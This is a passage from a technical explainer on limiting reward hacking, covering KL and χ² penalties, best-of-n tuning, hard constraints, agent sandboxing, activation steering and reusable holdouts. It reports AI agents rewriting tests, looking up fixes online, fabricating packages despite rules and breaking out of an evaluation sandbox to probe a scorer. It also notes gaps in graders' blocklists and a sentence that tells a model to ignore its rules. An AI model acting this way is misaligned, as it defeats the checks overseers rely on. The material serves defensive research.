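Reinforcement learning reached a similar result to best-of-n, but with a far larger KL divergence. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can affect both greatly. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise.

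Similar curves appear in direct alignment, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Direct alignment therefore still needs a limit on optimisation.

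### KL penalties and early stopping

With a KL penalty, training maximises E[R̂] − β·KL, and the ideal result gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R̂(y)/β)

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the original and concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs. In the five-output example with the first score, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 when β is around 0.16, but falls to 0.40 when β is 0.05. With the second score, every β gives a lower true reward than no optimisation.

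Early stopping is a simpler method, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training and keeps one from before its work deteriorates. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but did not change the gold score at a given divergence. At the same divergence, penalised runs also scored higher on the small reward model, so the gap between the two scores was larger. They caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

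If a penalty is a form of early stopping, it can compensate for a bad reward model only by giving up some of the benefit of training. The results of Coste and colleagues fit this account. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger than an ensemble did, and this lowered its final gold score.

Neither method can find the right stopping point from the score alone. In the five-output example, the score is still rising quickly when the true reward begins to fall. A developer who waited for the score to level off would stop too late, so they need an independent measure of quality, even if only for a few saved versions of the model.

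*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a different method, which steers training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the objective. The paper presents a theoretical link between flatness and the accuracy of the reward model, and reports better results than with a KL penalty, including less hacking of a judge on mathematics problems. Much of the evidence comes from models optimised against learned evaluators, and the win rates come from a GPT judge.

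### When a tiny change can earn an enormous score

The M√(KL/2) limit assumes that scoring errors are bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are instead heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an unlimited score while hardly diverging from the reference policy. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

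Suppose a policy's outputs are overscored by at least t points with probability 1/t². Errors of at least 1,000 points then occur once in a million outputs. Raising their frequency to 1% can increase the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.08 nats. Raising the frequency of errors of at least a million points to one in 100,000 gives the same benefit with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The more extreme the error, the less divergence is required for the same gain, and the quality of the outputs need not improve.

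With a light tail, extreme errors are too rare for this to work. If errors of at least t originally occurred with probability e⁻ᵗ, either version of the trick would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened.

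To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for text by a Llama model mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger reward model would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

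These reward models therefore show little sign of the catastrophic case. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the hopeful theorem may not apply either. The heavy-tailed proof shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but training might not find them. Bounding the reward above and below rules out this kind of failure but not ordinary hacking, which occurs in the five-output example even though every score is between 0 and 1.

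### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

KL takes the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become, so it increases slowly for outputs that were originally very rare. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E[π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]

with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. If an output becomes 1,000 times more probable, it adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the average that makes up KL, but 999 to the average that makes up χ².

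Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. They assume that the score and the true reward have a positive correlation r on the original policy's behaviour. After rescaling both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, the score is r times the true reward plus an error term uncorrelated with it. Optimisation can raise the average of that error term by at most √((1−r²)χ²). It follows that

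gain in R ≥ (1/r) · [gain in R̂ − √((1−r²)χ²)]

with each gain measured in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, the work must have improved. A higher correlation allows the policy to move farther before the guarantee runs out.

For Wahi's first score, r is about 0.93. The guaranteed improvement from best-of-n is largest at about ten samples, where the true reward is 0.67, close to the best possible 0.68. By 256 samples, no improvement is guaranteed. For the second score, r is about −0.43, so the theorem does not apply. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it a proxy, because it already ranks ordinary outputs badly.

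To use the formula, a developer has to estimate r from true ratings of a sample of the original policy's outputs. The developer does not need ratings of the hacked outputs, which would be much harder to collect in advance. The estimate can still be wrong if the sample is small. In the five-output example, 100 random outputs would contain no copy of e about 61% of the time, and the estimated correlation would then typically be a little too high. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework, in which the recommended strength of the penalty is the score's standard deviation times √(1−r²).

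Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on a chat model and on several simulated tasks. In one task, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes and the score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In another, self-driving cars can raise the average traffic speed by blocking motorway entrances. The table shows true rewards, where higher is better:

| Training | Chat | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
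|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| No limit | 9.16 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −1.33 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −1.29 |
| KL on situations and actions | n/a | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| χ² on situations and actions | n/a | −47.6 | −1.15 |

Any one of these limits was enough to prevent disaster. The choice between KL and χ² made a modest difference, which in chat was small compared with the variation between KL runs. For insulin, it mattered much more whether the penalty covered only the policy's actions or also the situations those actions led to. Giving a slightly smaller dose each time is a small change in action, but over many doses it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This distinction disappears for a chat model that gives a single reply, but it could matter for agents that take many steps.

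The table shows each method at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward. Developers do not normally have that reward, so they might choose a worse strength. For multi-step tasks, they also have to train a second network to estimate how far the distribution of situations and actions has moved.

### Limiting changes under another prompt

An ordinary KL penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training the model under one system prompt and penalising changes under another. They call the method persona-preserving regularisation, after the "default persona", the model's usual manner without a system prompt.

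They used Qwen3-4B and the coding environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda introduced in December 2025, where a model can pass by defining its own empty test function. Training took place under a prompt telling the model that it was a programmer. In each update, the method also measured how far the model's responses without a system prompt had moved from the original model's, and added a KL penalty for that movement. The results under the training prompt were:

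| Training | Correct solutions | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Across all four prompts tested, training without a penalty led to hacking rates of 42% to 55%, even when the prompt explicitly prohibited hacking. The persona-preserving penalty kept the rate at or below 0.2%.

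The evidence that it preserves more ability than an ordinary penalty is weaker. Its accuracy was 44.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, and the comparison includes only one strength of the ordinary penalty. A weaker one might have preserved more accuracy while still preventing hacking.

It is also unclear why a penalty under one prompt should stop hacking under another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes hacks rarer under every prompt, so the model seldom produces one for reinforcement learning to reward. An experiment with supervised training, where the model imitates given examples, supports part of this explanation. When the examples contained hacks, the penalty greatly reduced hacking under other prompts, but Qwen3-4B still hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt. The method may therefore work mainly by keeping the model from discovering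 hacks, and it might fail in a longer run or on a task where the hack is easier to find.

### Limits on selection

The simplest way to limit selection is to cap the number of samples. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, and the best-of-n formula bounds the divergence. For most evaluators, a useful cap will be well above the few samples for which the worst-case guarantee is informative, so the team has to choose the cap by experiment.

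A team can also draw many samples but rely less on their scores. Soft best-of-n returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. With two candidates that score 0.8 and 1.0, it returns the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at λ = 5 and almost always at λ = 50. A lower λ reduces the damage when the top candidate is a hack, but it also makes the system return the best answer less often when the evaluator is right.

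Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune for choosing these settings. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of outputs from the original model, with both the evaluator's score and an independent measure of true reward for each.
2. Replace each score by its rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
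3. For any number of samples n, estimate the true reward of best-of-n by weighting each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹.
4. Find the n at which this estimate stops rising.

The team can use the same outputs for every n instead of running a new search for each setting. In the five-output example with the first score, the procedure would choose eight samples. Versions for soft best-of-n adjust λ instead of n. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random from a Poisson distribution. It comes very close to the ideal result of KL-penalised training without changing the model's weights.

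One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and an evaluator made misleading only for the highest-scoring 5%. At about 50 samples or more, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another experiment, which used small reward models trained on noisy preferences, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, and tuning found settings near the peak. When the evaluator was wrong from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

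The independent true reward in step 1 is hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge or a reward model that is too expensive to run every time, which the team needs only once per calibration. If that second evaluator shares the first one's mistakes, HedgeTune will recommend too many samples. The calibration set must also contain the outputs that the search will find. With 256 samples, the winner is typically among the top 0.4% of outputs, and 100 random ratings would give almost no information about those. The second experiment avoided this problem by using about 12,600 scored responses per prompt, which would be impractical with human raters.

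Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem saying that the average true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n increases. They state it for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold that generally. For example, if four outputs in increasing order of score have probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.0999 and 0.0001 and true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, the average true reward is 0.40 with one sample, 0.60 with three, 0.01 with 50 and nearly 1 with 100,000. The theorem does hold if an output's true reward rises and then falls only once as its score increases. A team that cannot be sure of this should check the whole range of n it might use, because a search for a single turning point could find a low point instead of a peak.

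### Budgets for prompt edits

The easiest way to limit prompt optimisation is to cap the prompt's length, the number of edits in each round or the number of examples the optimiser may add. Wahi used such limits in production and also required the optimiser to state a general principle alongside any example it added. These limits make revisions easier to review and reduce how much test-case material can end up in the prompt.

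Such a budget does not limit how much the system's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent flags 10% of contract clauses, and an optimiser adds the words "flag every clause". If the agent then flags 99% of them, the divergence is at least 2.2 nats, which is too large for the M√(KL/2) limit to rule anything out.

Edit budgets are also easy to get round, even unintentionally. A single "edit" may replace a large block of text. A per-round limit allows large changes over many rounds, and a short rule can still contain the answer to a particular test case. Wahi therefore recommends recording the prompt's total length, all changes since the first version and any text reused from the evaluation.

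In Wahi's five-output example, a simplified stand-in for a prompt can shift the probabilities only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. This restriction helps with the first score, where the true reward ends at 0.60 because the limited change cannot move all the probability to the rare output e. With the second score, the true reward can fall to 0.04 under the same restriction, because the overrated output is already common. Real prompts do not work so simply, but the example shows why a small space of possible revisions is not necessarily safe.

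To limit behaviour directly, a team has to compare what the system does under the old and new prompts. One method is to sample outputs with the new prompt and average

ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)

over them, where π and π₀ give the probability of the same text under the new and old prompts. This estimates the KL divergence, but only if the team can get log-probabilities for a given text under either prompt. For long outputs, the estimate can also vary a lot from sample to sample.

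With only samples, the team can compare simpler features, such as how often the agent flags a clause. The divergence between two distributions of a feature is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of full outputs, so a big change in the feature means that behaviour has moved a long way. But behaviour can also move a long way without changing the feature. In Wahi's contract case, comparing flags could have missed the revision that put a fixed preamble at the start of every explanation.

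### What each limit requires

| Limit | Access needed to apply it | Evidence needed to set it well |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Weights, and log-probabilities from the current and original models | True ratings of outputs from several penalty strengths |
| Early stopping | Saved versions of the model during training | True ratings of outputs from those versions |
| χ² penalty | As for KL; in multi-step tasks, also a network that estimates how far behaviour has moved | True ratings of the original policy's behaviour, to estimate r |
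| Persona-preserving penalty | Weights, the original model's log-probabilities and control of the system prompt | Tests under several prompts |
| Sample cap or soft selection | Samples and the evaluator's scores | True ratings that include very high-scoring outputs |
| Edit or example budget | The prompt text | Tests of behaviour under the old and new prompts |

A team using a hosted model can apply the last two immediately. It can choose a sample cap without ratings, but it then can't tell whether the cap is on the rising or the falling side of the curve.

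## Blocking particular actions and outputs

A hard constraint removes an option, however high it would score. A penalty leaves the option available but subtracts from the score for taking it, so a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. The system may ignore an instruction not to take the option. Suppose a coding agent's workspace contains a file of answers. Telling the agent not to read the file is an instruction, taking off ten points if it does is a penalty, and deleting the file before the agent starts is a hard constraint.

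A hard constraint rules out one kind of behaviour and leaves the rest alone, whereas a KL penalty discourages every change in behaviour to some degree. Hard constraints are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. For example, a model that is blocked from reading the answers to a task can't earn reward for copying them.

### When breaking a rule still pays

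Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* is a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep versions that score well. It warns about rules written as penalties, where the system maximises

Obj = Score − w · Penalty

and programs that break the rule can still come out ahead.

Suppose a company uses AlphaEvolve to write a program that plans delivery routes. The score is the number of parcels delivered per day, and the penalty is the number of hours by which drivers exceed their legal limit:

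| Program | Parcels | Excess hours | Obj at w = 10 | Obj at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,120 | 8 | 1,040 | 960 |
| C | 1,300 | 12 | 1,180 | 1,060 |

Doubling the weight puts the legal program ahead of B, but C stays ahead of it until w exceeds 25. Breaking the limit raises the score whenever it delivers more than w extra parcels per excess hour, so a weight that works for the programs found so far may be too low for the next one. Small violations are especially hard to deter with a penalty. If driving one minute over the limit delivers one more parcel, it raises the score unless w is at least 60.

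Google Cloud advises users to raise the weight substantially. If that fails, it suggests adding a sentence to the problem description, such as "Solutions violating constraint X are invalid regardless of score." This is only an instruction unless the evaluator also refuses to score any program that breaks the limit, which makes it a hard constraint. A then takes priority regardless of the results on B and C. However, failed programs give the search less information, because a program one minute over the limit is treated the same as one ten hours over.

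Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve guide recommends hard checks for tampering. The evaluator examines each program's structure and returns no score if it finds forbidden names, such as `eval`, which runs text as code, or `os`, which gives access to the operating system. It also confirms that AlphaEvolve has changed only the part of the program it may rewrite. Other checks run the program twice on the same input to see whether the outputs match, and look for results that arrive within microseconds, which suggest a hard-coded answer. Google Cloud gives no figures for how much hacking these checks prevent.

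### Letting training set the penalty

Constrained policy optimisation adjusts the penalty's weight automatically. The developer sets a limit d on the average of some cost c, such as excess hours, and training tries to

maximise E[R̂] subject to E[c] ≤ d

A common method is to maximise E[R̂] − λ(E[c] − d). The algorithm raises the weight λ while the average cost E[c] is above the limit d and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average cost is below d. In the delivery example, λ would keep rising as long as the chosen programs overworked the drivers.

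*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models. The models trained on several reward models at once, each covering a different aspect of quality. Past a certain point, a higher score from one reward model went with worse results in evaluation. Constraints kept each score within its useful range, with the λ values as weights that changed during training. To set the limits, a developer needs some independent measure of quality, as with the stopping points for KL penalties.

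The constraint applies to an average, so it is weaker than a hard constraint. If c is 1 for each violation and d is 0.01, one output in a hundred may still break the rule. The constraint also covers only the cost that the system measures. If a program can hide its excess hours, those hours will not raise λ.

### Keeping agents away from answers and graders

A coding agent can read files, run commands and install software, so it has many ways to reach the answers or the grader. Developers block these mainly by changing the agent's environment.

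The most basic measure is to grade the work in a separate environment. The agent works in a container, an isolated workspace with its own files and software. When it finishes, the system takes only the submitted changes, applies them to a clean copy of the project and runs the tests there. If the agent has tampered with the test program in its own container, the tampering doesn't carry over to the clean copy. However, experiments by Zeng and colleagues showed that separation helps little when the agent can read the checker's code.

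An agent's submission might include an edited test file or changes to the settings that determine which tests run. A grader can prevent this tampering by restoring its own copies of the tests and rejecting submissions that change protected files. That would close the loophole in Wong and colleagues' coding environment, where the model could overwrite the tests.

The answer may also already be in the workspace. Many coding tasks come from bugs that programmers have since fixed, and a project's repository records every change to its code. If the developer copies the whole record into the workspace, the agent can look up the fix. Deleting the later changes is not always enough, because if the developer built the project with the fix applied, traces may remain in logs, compiled files or caches.

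The fix for a bug is usually public, so an agent with a clean workspace can still look it up online. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technology company Xiaomi reports that its own models did this. One agent, asked to repair a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read its source code. Other agents downloaded the corrected file, copied the current version of the whole project, or read the discussion of the original bug. Restricting network access prevents this, but agents also need the network to install legitimate software.

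Output filters check the format of finished work, or its "contract", meaning the fields and types that the receiving program expects. A team can run these mechanical checks before any judge sees the output. For example, the developer Reflection limited most answers to mathematics and science questions to 200 characters, partly to stop the model from hedging (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). But a format filter cannot check whether the content is right. The fixed preamble that fooled Wahi's contract judge would have passed any check for the required fields.

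### How three developers combine these measures

Beam, IQuest-Q1 and MiMo-V2.6 are open-weight models from late 2026 that learned to use tools through large-scale reinforcement learning. Their developers used similar safeguards. The table covers those that Reflection's report, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* describe for training:

| | Beam | IQuest-Q1 | MiMo-V2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository history | Removes changes made after the task's starting point | Same for software repair tasks | Same, and also cleans logs, compiled files and caches |
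| Network | Filters traffic from each workspace | Restricts the network or blocks individual commands | Isolates containers from sites that may hold the fix |
| Search for loopholes | Agents attack the tasks | Observed hacks become new blocking rules | An agent attacks the environments after each round of cleaning |
| Confirmed hacks | Zero reward | Removed from the training data | Zero reward |
| Measured effect | No figure given with the safeguards | No figure given with the safeguards | Confirmed hacks stay below 2% of attempts |

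In Reflection's synthetic terminal tasks, the agent and the grader originally shared one environment. This proved easy to hack, so the team separated them. For some software tasks, Reflection's graders also rejected unauthorised changes to test settings. Its network filter can send requests for software packages to a fixed snapshot of the package library. If the snapshot predates the fix that the agent is meant to write, the agent can install what it needs without finding the answer there.

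The IQuest team varied its restrictions by task. Some terminal tasks require the repository's history, so the team left it available and checked commands before they ran. When the system blocks a command, it tells the agent, which can continue without the forbidden material. For a benchmark in which agents reconstruct a program from its compiled version, the team built new containers that held only the compiled program and its documentation.

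Xiaomi put the most effort into finding gaps before training. Its attacking agent started from known hacks and found many routes that the team had not seen in training and that its cleaning procedure had missed. The team closed these routes and reran the agent, repeating the process until the agent could not find a successful hack in any environment.

The 2% figure for MiMo-V2.6 is encouraging, but it counts only hacks that the auditing system confirmed. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so if the figure is a share of all of them, it would still mean about 500 hacks per step. Xiaomi's account of these safeguards doesn't include a comparison run without them. The team had also trained the model on corrected examples of its own earlier hacking, and it withheld reward from confirmed hacks. The figure therefore reflects all these measures together and doesn't isolate the effect of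 the environment restrictions.

### Prohibition without enforcement

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested the effect of a written prohibition that nothing enforces. The agents had to set up software projects so that the projects' tests would run, but each project required a package that the agents could not legitimately obtain, such as one on a password-protected private server. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote a fake package or altered the tests, so Matter counted every pass as fabrication.

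Without a rule, an existing agent called SetupX, running on Qwen3.5 Plus, fabricated the dependency in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule that agents must not write a replacement for a missing package and must instead report that setup was impossible. Fabrication fell to 15 of 24 runs when the prompt repeated the rule at every step. When the rule was in the project's documentation instead, agents still fabricated the dependency in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the file.

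Some agents mentioned the rule and broke it in the same step. One acknowledged that it could not create a substitute, then decided that a fake package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." Matter cautions that such passages show what the agents wrote before acting, not necessarily why they acted.

Matter also built a simpler agent to compare several measures. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication:

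| Measure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule against replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| Direct prohibition in the system prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct prohibition and reporting tool; an accepted report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

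A rule that named the exact behaviour worked much better than a general policy. Qwen also needed a clear way to stop. With the direct prohibition alone, the 13 runs that did not fabricate continued to the 60-step limit. In the last condition, 15 of Qwen's 16 runs ended by reporting failure. None of the measures prevented the agents from setting up a control project whose dependencies were available.

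Ending the run when an agent reports a problem is a hard constraint, because the agent can't then go on to fake the package. But the agent still has to choose to report. Zero fabrications in 16 runs is also compatible with a true fabrication rate as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

The combination was less reliable in other agents. When Matter added the same text to Repo2Run, another existing agent, all 16 runs still ended in fabrication. Offering the report option as a tool, like the agent's other actions, reduced this only to 13 runs. Fabrication fell to zero after Matter also replaced the original prompt, which kept urging the agent to make the tests pass, with a shorter one that emphasised this less. In SetupX, the text alone reduced fabrication from 15 runs to 7, and the tool version reduced it to zero.

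An instruction can therefore be very effective in one system and useless in another. A grader could enforce the rule by rejecting any run in which the required package did not come from its real source. Matter suggests research into detecting replacements directly in the finished environment, but the experiments did not include such a check.

### Steering a model's activations

Developers can also intervene on the model's internal activations while it generates text. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used coding problems from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose altered tests contradict the task, so a program can pass only by cheating.

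Activations are long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Meek and colleagues looked for a direction in that space associated with hacking. They took passages of reasoning in which the model hacked and passages in which it declined to, averaged the activations in each group relative to the rest of the same attempt, and subtracted one average from the other to get the direction. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activations for one token, then the projection p = v·h is the amount of "hacking" in h.

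One way to steer is to push every token away from hacking by the same amount. Another is a cap, which changes only tokens whose projection exceeds a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

With τ = −8, a token with a projection of −3 moves to −8, while a token at −10 stays at −10. The researchers also trained a separate direction to make labelled hacking sentences less likely and honest statements more likely.

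Each row of the table covers 60 attempts at the altered problems and 60 at the original, solvable versions:

| Setting | Hacks | Honest submissions | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Optimised direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised direction, constant push of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
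| Written rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Steering clearly reduced hacking, but its effect on ability is less certain. With 60 attempts, the 90% confidence interval around the original 75% runs from 65% to 83%, so the apparent improvement to 82% and the drop to 65% could both be chance.

Written rules did about as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are more fragile. When they added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, the rules lost most of their benefit. They did not test a steered model with the same sentence, so the result does not show that steering is more robust.

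The directions also worked to some extent outside coding. On written tasks from another dataset, the model hacked 42% of the time without steering and 28% with a constant push along the original direction. An optimised direction with new target sentences reduced the hacking rate to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. The researchers had to use 91 examples from the new dataset to choose the steering strength.

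A cap puts a hard limit on one internal value but not on behaviour. The model can still hack if its activations differ from those in the labelled examples. These experiments steered a model with fixed weights, so they don't show whether a model in training would learn hacks that the chosen direction misses.

Steering requires access to the model's activations during generation, which a team using a hosted model normally doesn't have. The other constraints require only control of the agent's environment, its tools, or the program that grades its outputs.

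### Routes left open and honest work blocked

A constraint covers only the routes its author thought of. For example, Google Cloud's list of forbidden names doesn't include `open`, the standard Python function for reading files. The guide also recommends putting the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. A program could still open that file while running, unless the environment also blocks access to it.

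A filter that misses only a few hacks can still fail under heavy optimisation, just as an evaluator with rare errors can, because a longer search is more likely to find the gaps.

Blocking more ways to cheat tends to block more honest work. A check that runs a program twice will reject a legitimate algorithm that uses random numbers, unless the evaluator fixes the random seed. Reflection's network filter inspects encrypted traffic, which breaks programs that accept only one specific security certificate. According to Matter, restricting access to tests in the ImpossibleBench experiments reduced cheating, but hiding the tests entirely reduced the amount of legitimate work agents completed. As with repairs to a checker, a team should run honest attempts under each new restriction and count how many fail.

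A constraint also works only if its boundary holds, and a capable agent may attack that boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Meek and colleagues attribute the incident largely to misconfigured environments.

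## Holdouts, second evaluators and reruns as independent evidence

Better evaluators and tighter limits make hacking harder, but a developer can only tell whether the work improved by using a measurement that the optimiser has not influenced. Which hacks this measurement exposes depends on how it differs from the original score.

### Four kinds of independence

A second measurement can use new inputs, a different evaluator, a fresh execution of the work or a human reviewer:

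| What changes | A hack it can reveal | A hack it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A program that contains the answers to known test cases | A stock phrase that the judge overrates on every case |
| Evaluator | A stock phrase that only the first judge overrates | Answers memorised from the test cases |
| Execution | A pass that depended on altered files in the old workspace | A shortcut inside the submitted work |
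| Human review | A fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason | A program that looks right but fails on rare inputs |

In the contract case, the fixed preamble would probably have raised the pass rate on unseen clauses too if the team had scored them with the same judge. A second judge that did not overrate the preamble's vocabulary would have exposed the inflated scores, but its marks on the original clauses alone could not have shown whether the agent had memorised them. Wahi therefore recommends that developers state which kind of independence their evidence has.

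A fresh run shows whether a result depends on the circumstances that produced it. In software setup, for example, a static check tests whether a project's packages seem to be in place, without running anything. Matter reports that in the SetupX study, 90% of repositories passed such a check, but only 38% passed when the packages had to load inside the container.

Rerunning an agent's work doesn't expose a cheat if the cheat is one of the steps being rerun. Repo2Run, one of the agents that Matter tested, checks its work by rebuilding the environment from its recorded setup commands. If one of those commands writes a fake package, the rebuilt environment will contain it too.

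All of this evidence stays independent only while it earns no reward, for the same reason as a monitor's alarms.

### How a holdout wears out

A new holdout is good evidence because nobody has used its cases to choose a system. Once a team uses the results to decide what to keep, it favours systems that happen to do well on those cases.

Suppose a team has 20 versions of a prompt, all equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%. It tests each version on 100 cases and keeps the best. The standard deviation of one measured pass rate is

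√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

and the highest of 20 independent results is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore appear 8 or 9 points better than it is, although nobody has cheated. If all the versions face the same cases, they will tend to pass and fail the same ones, which makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it is about 6 points.

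Enlarging the holdout reduces the winner's false advantage only slowly. If results are independent, the team would need about 7,300 cases to reduce it to one point. Testing the winner once on 100 cases that played no part in the choice needs far fewer cases, and its score there will average 70%. A rerun on the old cases would remove only part of the error, because the winner's score may come partly from a lucky run and partly from cases that happen to suit it.

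The damage can be greater when each new candidate depends on earlier results. Suppose a holdout has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a program that knows nothing about them submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns only each sheet's total score. It reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, so that every sheet now scores at least 50, and then takes a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet would get about 79 questions right, compared with 62 or 63 for the best single sheet. On new questions, the program would still be right half the time.

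Wahi's optimiser never sees the held-out cases, and the system takes only the pass rate from them after each round. This stops the optimiser from copying held-out answers into the prompt. But Wahi notes that even a total score leaks information if a team repeatedly uses it to decide which version to keep or when to stop, and suggests keeping a final set of cases unused until the end.

### The reusable holdout

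Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to use one holdout many times. The analyst can study the training cases freely but can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on the training cases and on the holdout.
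2. Compare the two, with some random noise in the comparison. If they differ by less than a threshold, return the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, a prompt that scores 85% on the training cases and 84% on the holdout gets the answer 85%. A prompt that scores 90% and 78% gets an answer near 78%. (The paper's introduction describes the noise as added to the training score. The version here follows *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), which derives confidence bounds for the method.)

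The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing very little about any single record. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), by the same group, had connected this idea to overfitting. If an answer barely depends on any one case in the holdout, the analyst can't use it to tailor a candidate closely to the holdout cases. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

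The guarantee requires that cases be drawn independently from one distribution and that each be scored between 0 and 1. It can also be loose. In the 2019 bound, the guaranteed margin of error is at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and 1 − β is the confidence level. With a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence, that is about 18 points, though actual errors may be much smaller.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy on the holdout is at least 80%. The analyst learns little if nearly all the answers are "yes". With 100 questions and at most three "no" answers, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers, compared with about 10³⁰ without that limit. With fewer possible sequences, the analyst has fewer ways to adapt later candidates to the holdout.

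Neither method can detect a scoring error that affects both the training and holdout cases. If a judge overrates a stock phrase, using that phrase raises both scores, and Thresholdout detects no discrepancy between them.

### How much two cases can show

Most of the holdouts in Wahi's field report have only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have none. Wahi defends only one claim of generalisation, from a suite of 100 contract-editing cases. Before optimisation, the system split them into 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones, with similar proportions of passes and failures, and kept the split fixed. The training pass rate rose by 11.1 points and the held-out pass rate by 10.5. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence.

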